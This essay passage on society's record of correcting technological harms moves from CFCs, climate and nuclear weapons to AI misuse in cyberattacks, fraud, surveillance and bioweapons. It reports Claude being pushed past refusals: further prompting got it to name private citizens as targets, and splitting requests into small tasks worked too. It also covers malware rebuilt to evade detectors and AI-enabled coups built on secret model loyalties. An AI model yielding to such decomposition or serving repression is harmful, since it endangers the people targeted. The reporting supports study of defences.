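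The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which at first required only a 50% cut in CFCs. Aircraft measurements that month implicated chlorine, and an international panel confirmed in March 1988 that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, then promised to stop making them. Later agreements turned the cut into a ban, which covered poorer countries from 2010.

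The Montreal Protocol's Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. In November 2026 they agreed to provide a further $695 million for 2027 to 2029 to help poorer countries comply. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

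The ozone layer's recovery is hard to see from one year to the next. The 2025 ozone hole was among the smallest in decades, but NOAA (2026) ranks the 2026 hole seventh-largest in 48 years and attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. The 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

In the 2006 ozone assessment, scientists expected chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere to fall back to pre-1980 levels by 2049. In the 2022 assessment, they expected this by 2066. University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the later date to changes in the models, leaks from old equipment and emissions from chemicals that the Montreal Protocol still allows as raw materials. Reimann, Western and colleagues calculate in *Continuing Industrial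 Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that the raw-material emissions alone could delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years.

The CFC phase-out is still the best case for the self-correction claim, and it met all four conditions. A NASA-led team calculated in 2009 that without the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Scientists found the problem, governments made the rules, and companies supplied the substitutes. The phase-out was easier because a few large companies made most of the CFCs and could also sell the replacements.

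### Fossil fuels and the climate

Coal-fired steam engines were pumping water out of English mines by 1712. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C, which he thought would make the climate more pleasant. In 1965 President Johnson's science advisers warned him that carbon dioxide might change the climate markedly by 2000. They discussed spreading reflective particles over the oceans as the remedy, but didn't propose burning less fuel.

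Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, and in 1995 the UN's climate panel found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. Governments added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, but emissions kept growing.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels this year, down 0.4%. Solar and wind power helped, but so did a conflict involving Iran that disrupted oil supplies. Including deforestation and other land use, total emissions rose from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. At that rate, the world will use up the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C of warming in less than four years.

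A 2021 study of 732 places in 43 countries attributed 37% of heat-related deaths between 1991 and 2018 to human-caused warming. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and little is being removed. Excluding tree planting, a year of removal at the current rate offsets less than half an hour of fossil fuel emissions.

Scientists have detected climate change, and engineers have found much of the remedy. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper in the 2010s, after German subsidies created a market and Chinese factories supplied it. Courts have occasionally helped. In 2019, for example, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions faster. Countries are still only partly willing to act, and one that cuts its own emissions bears the cost while sharing the benefit with everyone. India's emissions are growing by 4.4% this year, while the European Union's are falling by 1.5%.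 It is already too late to repair much of the damage, including the extinction of species.

### Nuclear weapons

In June 1945 James Franck and other scientists on the atomic bomb project warned that a surprise attack on Japan with the bomb would start an arms race. Two months later the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people. The bombings made clear what the weapons did, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

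People fairly quickly corrected one part of the harm from nuclear weapons, the radioactive fallout from open-air tests. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers collected children's baby teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. Tens of thousands of American women marched against testing in 1961. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to test only underground. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from the Nevada tests would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers.

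The danger of nuclear war remains. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended and the United States and Russia agreed to cuts. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

Several accidents came close to disaster:

- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.
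- During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
- In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

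Intelligence helped in all three cases, for example in designing a safety switch and in doubting a computer. People recognised the danger of nuclear weapons immediately, but the remedy is still incomplete because no one has found a reliable defence against a large attack and no nuclear power will disarm while its rivals stay armed. Whether corrections came in time has depended partly on luck.

### How long correction took

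| | First use | First warning | Accepted proof | Remedy | From warning to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1970s | First full ban 1986, last 2021 | 64 to 99 years |
| CFCs | 1930 | 1974 | 1988 | Treaty 1987, worldwide ban 2010 | 13 to 36 years |
| Fossil fuels | 1712 | 1965 | 1995 | Incomplete | 61 years so far |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945 | 1945 | Test ban 1963, danger of war remains | 18 years for fallout, 81 so far for war |

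Some of these dates are matters of judgement. Counting Arrhenius's calculation as a warning, for example, gives a lag of 130 years for fossil fuels. But on any reasonable dating, proof of harm and action are only loosely connected. Governments acted on CFCs before the harm was fully proven, and nuclear weapons still exist even though their harm was fully proven in 1945. The longest delays came after people knew a good deal about the danger and had at least part of a solution.

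### Manufactured doubt

Some of that delay was deliberate. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in 1969, and other industries sold it as well.

For decades the leading American authority on lead and health was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the makers of leaded petrol. He found lead in everyone he tested, including people who never worked with it, and concluded that a certain amount was natural and harmless. Patterson replied that petrol and other sources had already contaminated everyone, so Kehoe had no clean group for comparison. Green Car Reports says that General Motors and other companies paid for studies to create a false impression of safety. According to the Indian magazine Down To Earth, misinformation about unleaded petrol was still one of the obstacles when the UN took its campaign to Africa.

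The oil company Exxon had excellent climate scientists. In 2023, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared its internal forecasts from 1977 to 2003 with what happened and found that most had been accurate. But in public the company stressed how uncertain the science was. A 1998 plan drafted at the American Petroleum Institute defined victory as getting ordinary citizens to "understand" the uncertainties in climate science.

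In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced several of these campaigns to the same few physicists. One was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who directed a research programme for a tobacco company before he disputed global warming. Oreskes and Conway think these men mainly wanted to protect free markets from regulation. If so, the physicists may well have believed what they said, and their ability made them more effective.

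Manufactured doubt is awkward for Deutsch, who credits progress to traditions of criticism, because outsiders can't easily tell it from real criticism. The people who spread it also ask for more data, propose other causes and point out real gaps. The critics of leaded petrol had the harder task, because they had to win the argument while the manufacturers only had to prolong it, earning money every year it lasted. Criticism can still work against well-paid opposition, as it eventually did on lead, tobacco and CFCs.

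### Markets as a form of intelligence

Techno-optimists often expect markets to correct harms. Andreessen calls the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". He borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no planner could gather all the knowledge scattered among millions of people, but that prices let people act on it anyway. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less without having to know why. A firm that misjudges what people want loses money until it changes or closes.

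Fortune (2023) observed that the manifesto describes this machine as spiralling continuously upward and leaves out centuries of market crashes. A deeper problem is that prices reflect only the costs that buyers or sellers pay, and not externalities, which are costs that fall on someone else. Suppose the leaking chemical works does the town $10 million of harm a year and could stop the leak with a filter costing $1 million a year. The filter is worth buying, but the works would pay for it and the town would get the benefit. A manager who bought it out of decency would have to charge more than a competitor who didn't.

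Economists have two standard remedies for such harms. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that the government should tax the harm. A factory taxed $10 million a year for a leak would buy a filter at once. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the two sides can reach a deal themselves if legal rights are clear and bargaining is easy. That could work for one factory and one town, but it couldn't have worked for leaded petrol, because the lead came from hundreds of millions of cars and got into children who were too young to bargain.

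Markets correct harms that fall on customers. The optimists' best example is air travel. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Airlines have reason to prevent crashes, which are obvious, frighten customers and destroy expensive aircraft. But even in aviation, public investigators find the causes of crashes and regulators make the industry address them.

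Once a law makes harm expensive, markets are good at finding cheap remedies. From 1982 American regulators let refineries trade permits for the lead they still used, so the refineries that could remove it most cheaply did so first. The programme supports Andreessen's view of markets as a discovery machine, but refineries started looking for ways to remove lead only after scientists, campaigners and courts had given them a reason to.

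### Who gained from past technology

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson question whether new technology benefits most people, even when it doesn't poison anyone. They use the term "productivity bandwagon" for the hopeful view that when machines let workers produce more, employers want more workers and pay them better.

Acemoglu and Johnson think higher productivity raises wages only if the technology makes an *additional* worker more valuable and workers have enough bargaining power to get a share of the gains. Suppose ten weavers make 100 metres of cloth a day. The owner buys looms with which two people can make 200 metres, and a third would add nothing. Output per worker has risen from 10 metres to 100, but the owner has no reason to rehire the other eight or raise anyone's pay.

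Acemoglu and Johnson's main example is Britain's industrial revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages 123%. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the improvement to railways and other industries that needed more workers, and to trade unions, factory laws and the extension of the vote. Their grimmer example is American slavery, where the cotton gin made plantations far more profitable and owners responded by extending slavery westward and forcing enslaved people to work harder.

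Allen attributes the turning point in British wages mostly to capital accumulation, which doesn't require political change. Andreessen's manifesto also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, while nearly all the rest goes to consumers. This is good evidence against the claim that inventors keep all the gains. But the estimate is an average across the economy and leaves out externalities, so it doesn't separate the weaver who lost his living from the customer who bought cheaper cloth.

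Both of Allen's periods fit some version of optimism, since wages did catch up, but a weaver who was 20 in 1780 would have been 80 by then. *Power and Progress* also bears on the willingness to correct harms, because people harmed by a technology have to be able to make others listen. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that AI used mainly to automate work and monitor workers will weaken that ability.

### What growth paid for and what rules prevented

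Optimists can reply that this account dwells too much on technology's harms and barely considers its benefits. In 1800 more than 40% of children died before the age of five, and now fewer than 5% do. Industrial growth, much of it powered by coal and oil, paid for the vaccines, sewers and hospitals that brought the death rate down. It also paid for the satellites that monitor the ozone layer and the laboratories that found lead in children's teeth. The fund that helps poorer countries replace CFCs depends on rich countries having money to give.

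The view that countries correct technological harms as they get richer is largely right, but it doesn't explain the delays. Nearly every country in sub-Saharan Africa still used leaded petrol in 2002, and all of them had stopped by 2006 without having become rich. The United States was already the richest country in the world when it approved leaded petrol, and it kept using the fuel for decades.

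A stronger reply is that regulators make mistakes too, and nuclear power is the usual example. For each unit of electricity, coal kills several hundred times as many people as nuclear power through accidents and air pollution. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels. Germany nevertheless decided to close its reactors. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha calculated that the closures led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, because coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost power.

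Regulation was only one of nuclear power's problems. Interest rates also rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected, and some companies managed construction badly. But the example shows that a precaution can kill people, and that these deaths are as easy to overlook as the deaths from lead. People blame regulators for a reactor accident but seldom for the smoke from the coal plant that ran instead. Societies therefore need a way to correct their regulators as well as their industries, and the same four conditions apply.

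### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why technologies are hard to control. Early on, a society could easily change course but doesn't know what harm to expect. By the time it knows, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge still thought control was possible. Like Popper, he advised people to prefer choices they could reverse cheaply and to keep alternatives available.

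CFCs fit the dilemma well, since they had been on sale for 44 years before Molina and Rowland's warning. Better monitoring could have shortened the wait. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) used climate models to estimate when today's satellites would have detected the damage if they had existed in 1950. Their estimate was 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, 17 years before the warning. The main cause at that stage was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent widely used before CFCs. They assume instruments that nobody had, but their result suggests that a society can ease the dilemma by monitoring for harm before it has a particular reason to.

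Leaded petrol fits less well. Clark warned against it before the first sale, when a ban would have cost almost nothing. But he lacked proof, and products were then presumed safe until someone proved them harmful. If the companies had been required to show that leaded petrol was safe, they might have turned to ethanol. Requiring the same proof for nuclear power would have stopped a technology that saved lives, so the burden of proof can't always fall on the inventor. Placing it there matters most where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

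### Only survivors can look back

Even a perfect record of correcting past harms would be weaker evidence than it seems, because of survivorship bias. Nobody is left to write the history of a civilisation that failed to correct a fatal mistake, so every history of near-disasters comes from survivors.

In a simplified example, 1,000 civilisations each live with nuclear weapons for 80 years, and a nuclear war would kill everyone in the civilisation where it happened. About 450 survive if the risk of war is 1% a year, and about 920 if it is 0.1%. In both cases, historians in every surviving civilisation look back on 80 years without a nuclear war, and some will conclude that their institutions must be very good at preventing one.

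On the usual way of reasoning about evidence, 80 years of survival is still some evidence for the lower risk, because survival is about twice as likely at that risk. Some philosophers think it is weaker evidence than that, since nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. On either view, it doesn't distinguish well between a fairly safe world and a dangerous one. Near-accidents such as Goldsboro are more informative, because they show how many safeguards failed.

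The bias hardly affects the other cases. Leaded petrol would not have killed everyone, so if countries had kept using it, we would still have been here to record the failure. Those records are good evidence about harms that people can survive, but poorer evidence about existential risks, including the black balls in Bostrom's urn.

The ozone layer may have come closer to disaster than it appears. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If the chemical industry had happened to develop bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

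## People using AI to do harm, and AI used to stop them

Leaded petrol poisoned children as a side effect, and once countries had banned the fuel, the ban kept working. Misuse is harder to correct because the people responsible want the harm, or want something that requires it, and they adapt, as a burglar who meets a better lock tries the window. AI can help both attackers and defenders, so whether intelligence can be relied on to correct its own harms depends partly on which of them AI helps more, and how soon.

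The evidence varies a good deal in quality. Some of it is counts of actual crimes, some is results from tests of what AI models can do, and some is forecasts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to review, found strong evidence that criminals and states use AI for harm, but very little systematic data on how much harm results.

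### Cyberattacks

When Bengio and colleagues published their survey in February, they knew of no real cyberattack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. The closest was an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people made only the critical decisions, according to the company whose models the attackers used. This was out of date by November. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google's security researchers had found a system that attacked known software flaws with no human input.

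*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger, lists 27 attacks from 2024 in which investigators reported or credibly suspected the use of AI, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. In the rest, it only assisted a person. The ledger counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from investigators looking harder.

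Official figures show no such jump up to the end of 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), an annual count of complaints about online crime, records 3,611 complaints of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. That was 14% more than in 2024, after a 12% rise the year before. The change seems to have come in 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) describes the first five attacks using AI agents that the Swiss have confirmed. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure.

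AI companies can detect some harmful uses of their own models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity had used AI to write malware. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes a 2025 campaign in which criminals used Anthropic's coding tool to extort at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show what is typical, and it can observe only the use of its own models.

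Speed may matter more than numbers. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Intruders at an internet provider compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Defenders used to gain time by learning to recognise an attacker's tools, which the attacker then had to replace at some expense. But Anthropic found a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could recognise the group's malware, and rebuilt it until the products couldn't.

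The NCSC's findings are more reassuring, at least about the remedy. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, the AI tools are so far easy to spot, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen. But organisations have known about that practice for years, and many didn't use it, as happened with the remedy for leaded petrol. Attackers can now take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

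### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to online crime in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports more than 22,000 such complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. The FBI thinks these figures may be too low. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer's voice or photograph was genuine.

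*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) cites a much larger figure from the Consumer Federation of America, $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure for AI, and the federation's estimate for all online scams is also about seven times the FBI's total, so the $6.3 billion looks like the same complaints scaled up for under-reporting rather than a separate measurement.

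Fraud was growing quickly even without AI. Reported losses to investment scams rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $6.6 billion in 2024 and $8.6 billion in 2025. The FBI could tie $632 million of the 2025 losses to AI. Even if all of those losses were new, they would account for less than a third of that year's increase. Tests suggest that AI could contribute much more. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes a more recent worry, that attackers are using AI to abuse trusted business procedures and make firms pay out money.

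Banks and police can sometimes reverse a fraud if they hear of it quickly. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers worth $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%, of the money. The frozen money equals only about 3% of the losses Americans reported. Detection is often the obstacle. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% did not know they were being cheated.

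Sexual deepfakes are fake images or videos that put a real person into a sexual scene, usually without consent. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said somebody had made such images of them. The true share could be higher, because victims don't always find out. Most victims are women and girls, and schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps on their classmates.

Better detection does little for these victims. In one study, warning labels raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to only 21.6%, and even perfect labels wouldn't solve the problem. A girl whose classmates are passing round a fake nude photograph suffers even if they all know it is fake, and nobody can make them forget it. Companies can stop their own image generators from producing such pictures, but they can't do much about open-weight models, which anyone can download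 and alter.

### Surveillance and repression

The police can pursue criminals who use AI, but when a government uses AI against its own people, the institutions that would normally correct the harm are the ones causing it.

Anthropic found that a single consultant had used its model Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local computers with a different AI model, so the ban didn't affect it.

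In China, an intelligence unit that monitors religious groups has shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office, which produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. An Iranian organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a single year. Claude refused some of the requests in these cases, but not reliably. It first declined to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to the Chinese police, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

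This evidence shows how security services use AI, but nobody outside those services can count how many people they have arrested or frightened into silence as a result.

### Biological weapons

The possible harm from biological weapons is far greater, and almost all the evidence comes from tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at solving problems in virology experiments. Researchers use "uplift studies" to learn whether such knowledge helps a would-be attacker. In these studies, some people attempt a harmless substitute task with AI and others with only the internet. Early studies found little or no benefit from AI, but a later one, using a model without relevant safeguards, found a substantial benefit.

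Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attack failed because the cult had apparently grown a harmless strain, a mistake that an AI with expert knowledge might catch. But an AI adviser can't supply the equipment and materials or carry out delicate laboratory work, and some experts think these obstacles will stop most novices. Any estimate of how many people a biological weapon made with AI help might kill is a forecast.

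Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Makers of specialised AI tools for biology have done less. A survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

Anthropic's five biological cases from 2026 show how hard it is to judge intent. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. One group wanted help with a grant application for research, planned at a military institute, that could make a virus spread more easily. Such research can lead to better vaccines or to a worse disease. Claude's safeguards blocked the requests, and the users took them to more permissive models. If users can switch so easily, protection is limited by the safeguards of the least careful company with a capable model.

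### When more investment helps the defender

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of an attack with the cost of defending against it. People also use the phrase to mean how often attacks happen or how much damage they do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that how to shift the balance towards defence is a more important question than which side is ahead.

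In 2019 the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that in some kinds of conflict, when both sides invest more, the growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. For example, when two small armies face each other along a long border, the defenders leave gaps. As both armies grow, the attackers become strong enough to break through those gaps, until the defenders have enough troops to hold the whole line.

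Software may work in a similar way. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently with equally good tools. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the defenders miss. If each side finds a share *p* of the flaws, attackers can expect to have 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) they can use.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
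|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

If AI improves both sides from 10% to 50%, the program becomes nearly three times as exposed, although neither side has gained on the other. If AI then improves both to 99%, the program becomes safer than it was at either earlier level. An optimist could therefore be right about where AI leads even if the few years before that are dangerous. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects something like this, with AI helping attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term.

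Attackers usually need only one way in, which makes large systems hard to defend. If a system has 100 parts and each has a 1% chance of an exploitable flaw, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If defenders use AI to cut the chance per part to 0.1%, the chance for the whole system falls to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. But if AI also makes code so easy to produce that the system grows to 1,000 parts, the chance goes back up to about 63%.

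It also assumes that a flaw is gone once a defender finds it. But someone has to write a patch and every user has to install it. The patch also gives attackers a good idea of where the flaw was. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program and 95% of them install the patch within a week. That leaves 500 exposed, and an AI can try them all at little cost. The system that Google's researchers found was exploiting flaws that already had patches. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only if companies invest in defence. A bank probably will, but a small hospital may have no one responsible for security.

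In biology, defenders may never gain the advantage, because nobody can send out an update for the human immune system. Even if an AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would have to test it, manufacture it and persuade billions of others to take it, while the germ spread by itself. Giving defenders more powerful AI might not be enough either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise found that the effect of extra investment varied widely between technologies, and that missiles probably favour the attacker.

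### Proofs and cryptography

Defenders already have some good results. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Under the simple model above, attackers who did equally well would still have about 18 usable flaws out of 100, so finding flaws faster may not be enough for some time.

Formal verification avoids this race by ruling out whole classes of flaw. An engineer states exactly what a program must never do and proves mathematically that it never does it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. Ordinary testing shows only that the program worked on the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification has been too laborious for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

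AI makes formal software verification much cheaper. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found. Anthropic's partner in the work was Theorem.

A proof covers only the property it proves. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This guards against a common kind of flaw, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or stop an employee from giving a password to a stranger. Many of the weaknesses the NCSC describes, such as forgotten keys, are mistakes in how people use software, and would remain even if all code were perfectly verified.

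In early December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that AI had exposed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. As recently as February, Bengio and colleagues had listed breaking encryption among the tasks that needed abilities AI lacked.

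The companies told the US government before telling the public. They haven't named the algorithms or published their methods, and they don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat. Britain's cyber agency confirmed the discovery and agreed that the threat isn't immediate, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. A remedy exists because the weaknesses don't affect newer US standards that cryptographers had designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

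Secrecy makes more sense here than for an ordinary software bug. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software helps its defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to hide and programmers fix them once they learn of them. An army, by contrast, gains nothing from publishing a map of its minefields. Replacing the internet's cryptography takes far longer than patching a program, so publishing the methods now would help attackers for years before the replacement was finished. But two companies made the discovery independently, which suggests that others could make it soon. Anyone who has been storing stolen encrypted messages may also be able to read them later, because a new standard can't protect messages they already have.

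So far this is a good example of self-correction. Detection came early, a remedy was ready, and those who found the problem were willing to report what they knew. Human and artificial intelligence contributed a good deal to the early detection and the remedy, but the willingness to report depended on who had found the problem.

### Building the defences first

In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023) proposed a way to make such outcomes depend less on luck. He wrote it a month after Andreessen's manifesto and shares much of its enthusiasm. He thinks the benefits of technology have been enormous and that even a decade's delay is very harmful. But he believes the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit won't automatically lead in the right direction. His programme, d/acc, is to accelerate technologies that favour defence. The "d" can also stand for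 "decentralisation" or "differential".

Buterin describes four kinds of defence:

- **Large-scale physical defence** protects people from physical attack and from the collapse of the systems they live on, for example with resilient supplies of food and power.
- **Biological defence** includes cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines.
- **Cyber defence** includes cryptography, secure hardware and formal verification.
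- **Information defence** helps people judge what is true, for example by letting readers with different politics add notes to misleading posts.

These defences appeal partly because many of them work without anyone having to identify the attacker. Cleaning the air in a school works against a germ from a laboratory, a germ from a bat and an ordinary cold. This partly answers the worry about biology, since a defence already in place doesn't have to be developed while the germ spreads.

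The obvious objection is that many tools can be used for both harm and defence. The AI frameworks used in the attacks the NCSC describes began as tools for testing an organisation's own security. Researchers once made trivial changes to software meant to make molecules less toxic, and used it to make them more toxic. Encryption protects both dissidents and criminals. A country with a missile shield may be tempted to strike first. Bengio and colleagues note that strict limits on what AI will do in cybersecurity can hamper defenders, who need the same skills as attackers.

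Buterin's proposal, d/acc, can survive this objection if it claims only that some technologies help defenders more than others. An air filter is almost useless as a weapon. An attacker who reads a proof that a program is safe learns only to look elsewhere. An AI that finds software flaws is useful to both sides, but it helps defenders more if they get it first, and some developers already restrict such products to organisations they have vetted. But d/acc can't guarantee that a good defence exists for every attack, or that anyone will pay for it. Most schools, for example, still don't filter their air, though they would benefit in every flu season.

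### Those who control the strongest AI

Restricting powerful AI to trusted organisations protects everyone from outsiders, but not from the organisations themselves. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, perhaps one person, seize control of a state.

People who try to take power by force have always needed help from many others, who can refuse. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners against Mikhail Gorbachev's government collapsed within days, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies later adopt. Or a few people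 could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and cyberattack.

None of this has happened, and some of it may prove difficult. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but Bengio and colleagues report that it is not known whether such tampering is feasible in practice, and that some researchers expect security measures to prevent it. The Chinese religious affairs unit is a small but real example of the first mechanism. It once needed many teams of analysts, and now few people are left who might leak information, work slowly or resign in disgust.

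Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power, that independent experts check them for secret loyalties, and that no person or office have sole access to the most capable systems. Anthropic's experience suggests that refusals alone won't be enough. In one of its Iranian cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did worse when the user divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

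People could also lose power without anybody seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does most of the work, the state can get its revenue from the machines' owners, much as some oil-rich governments fund themselves from oil and can ignore their citizens. People might still vote, but they would have less bargaining power, and losing influence over the economy would make it harder to defend their influence over politics.

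This would undermine correction in general. British workers eventually got their share of the gains from industry partly because they could strike. Laws can outlast the conditions that produced them, and retired people in rich democracies do no paid work, yet politicians are wary of them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and it isn't clear who would have a similar reason to look after a whole population whose work was no longer needed.

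### Whether careful companies should race

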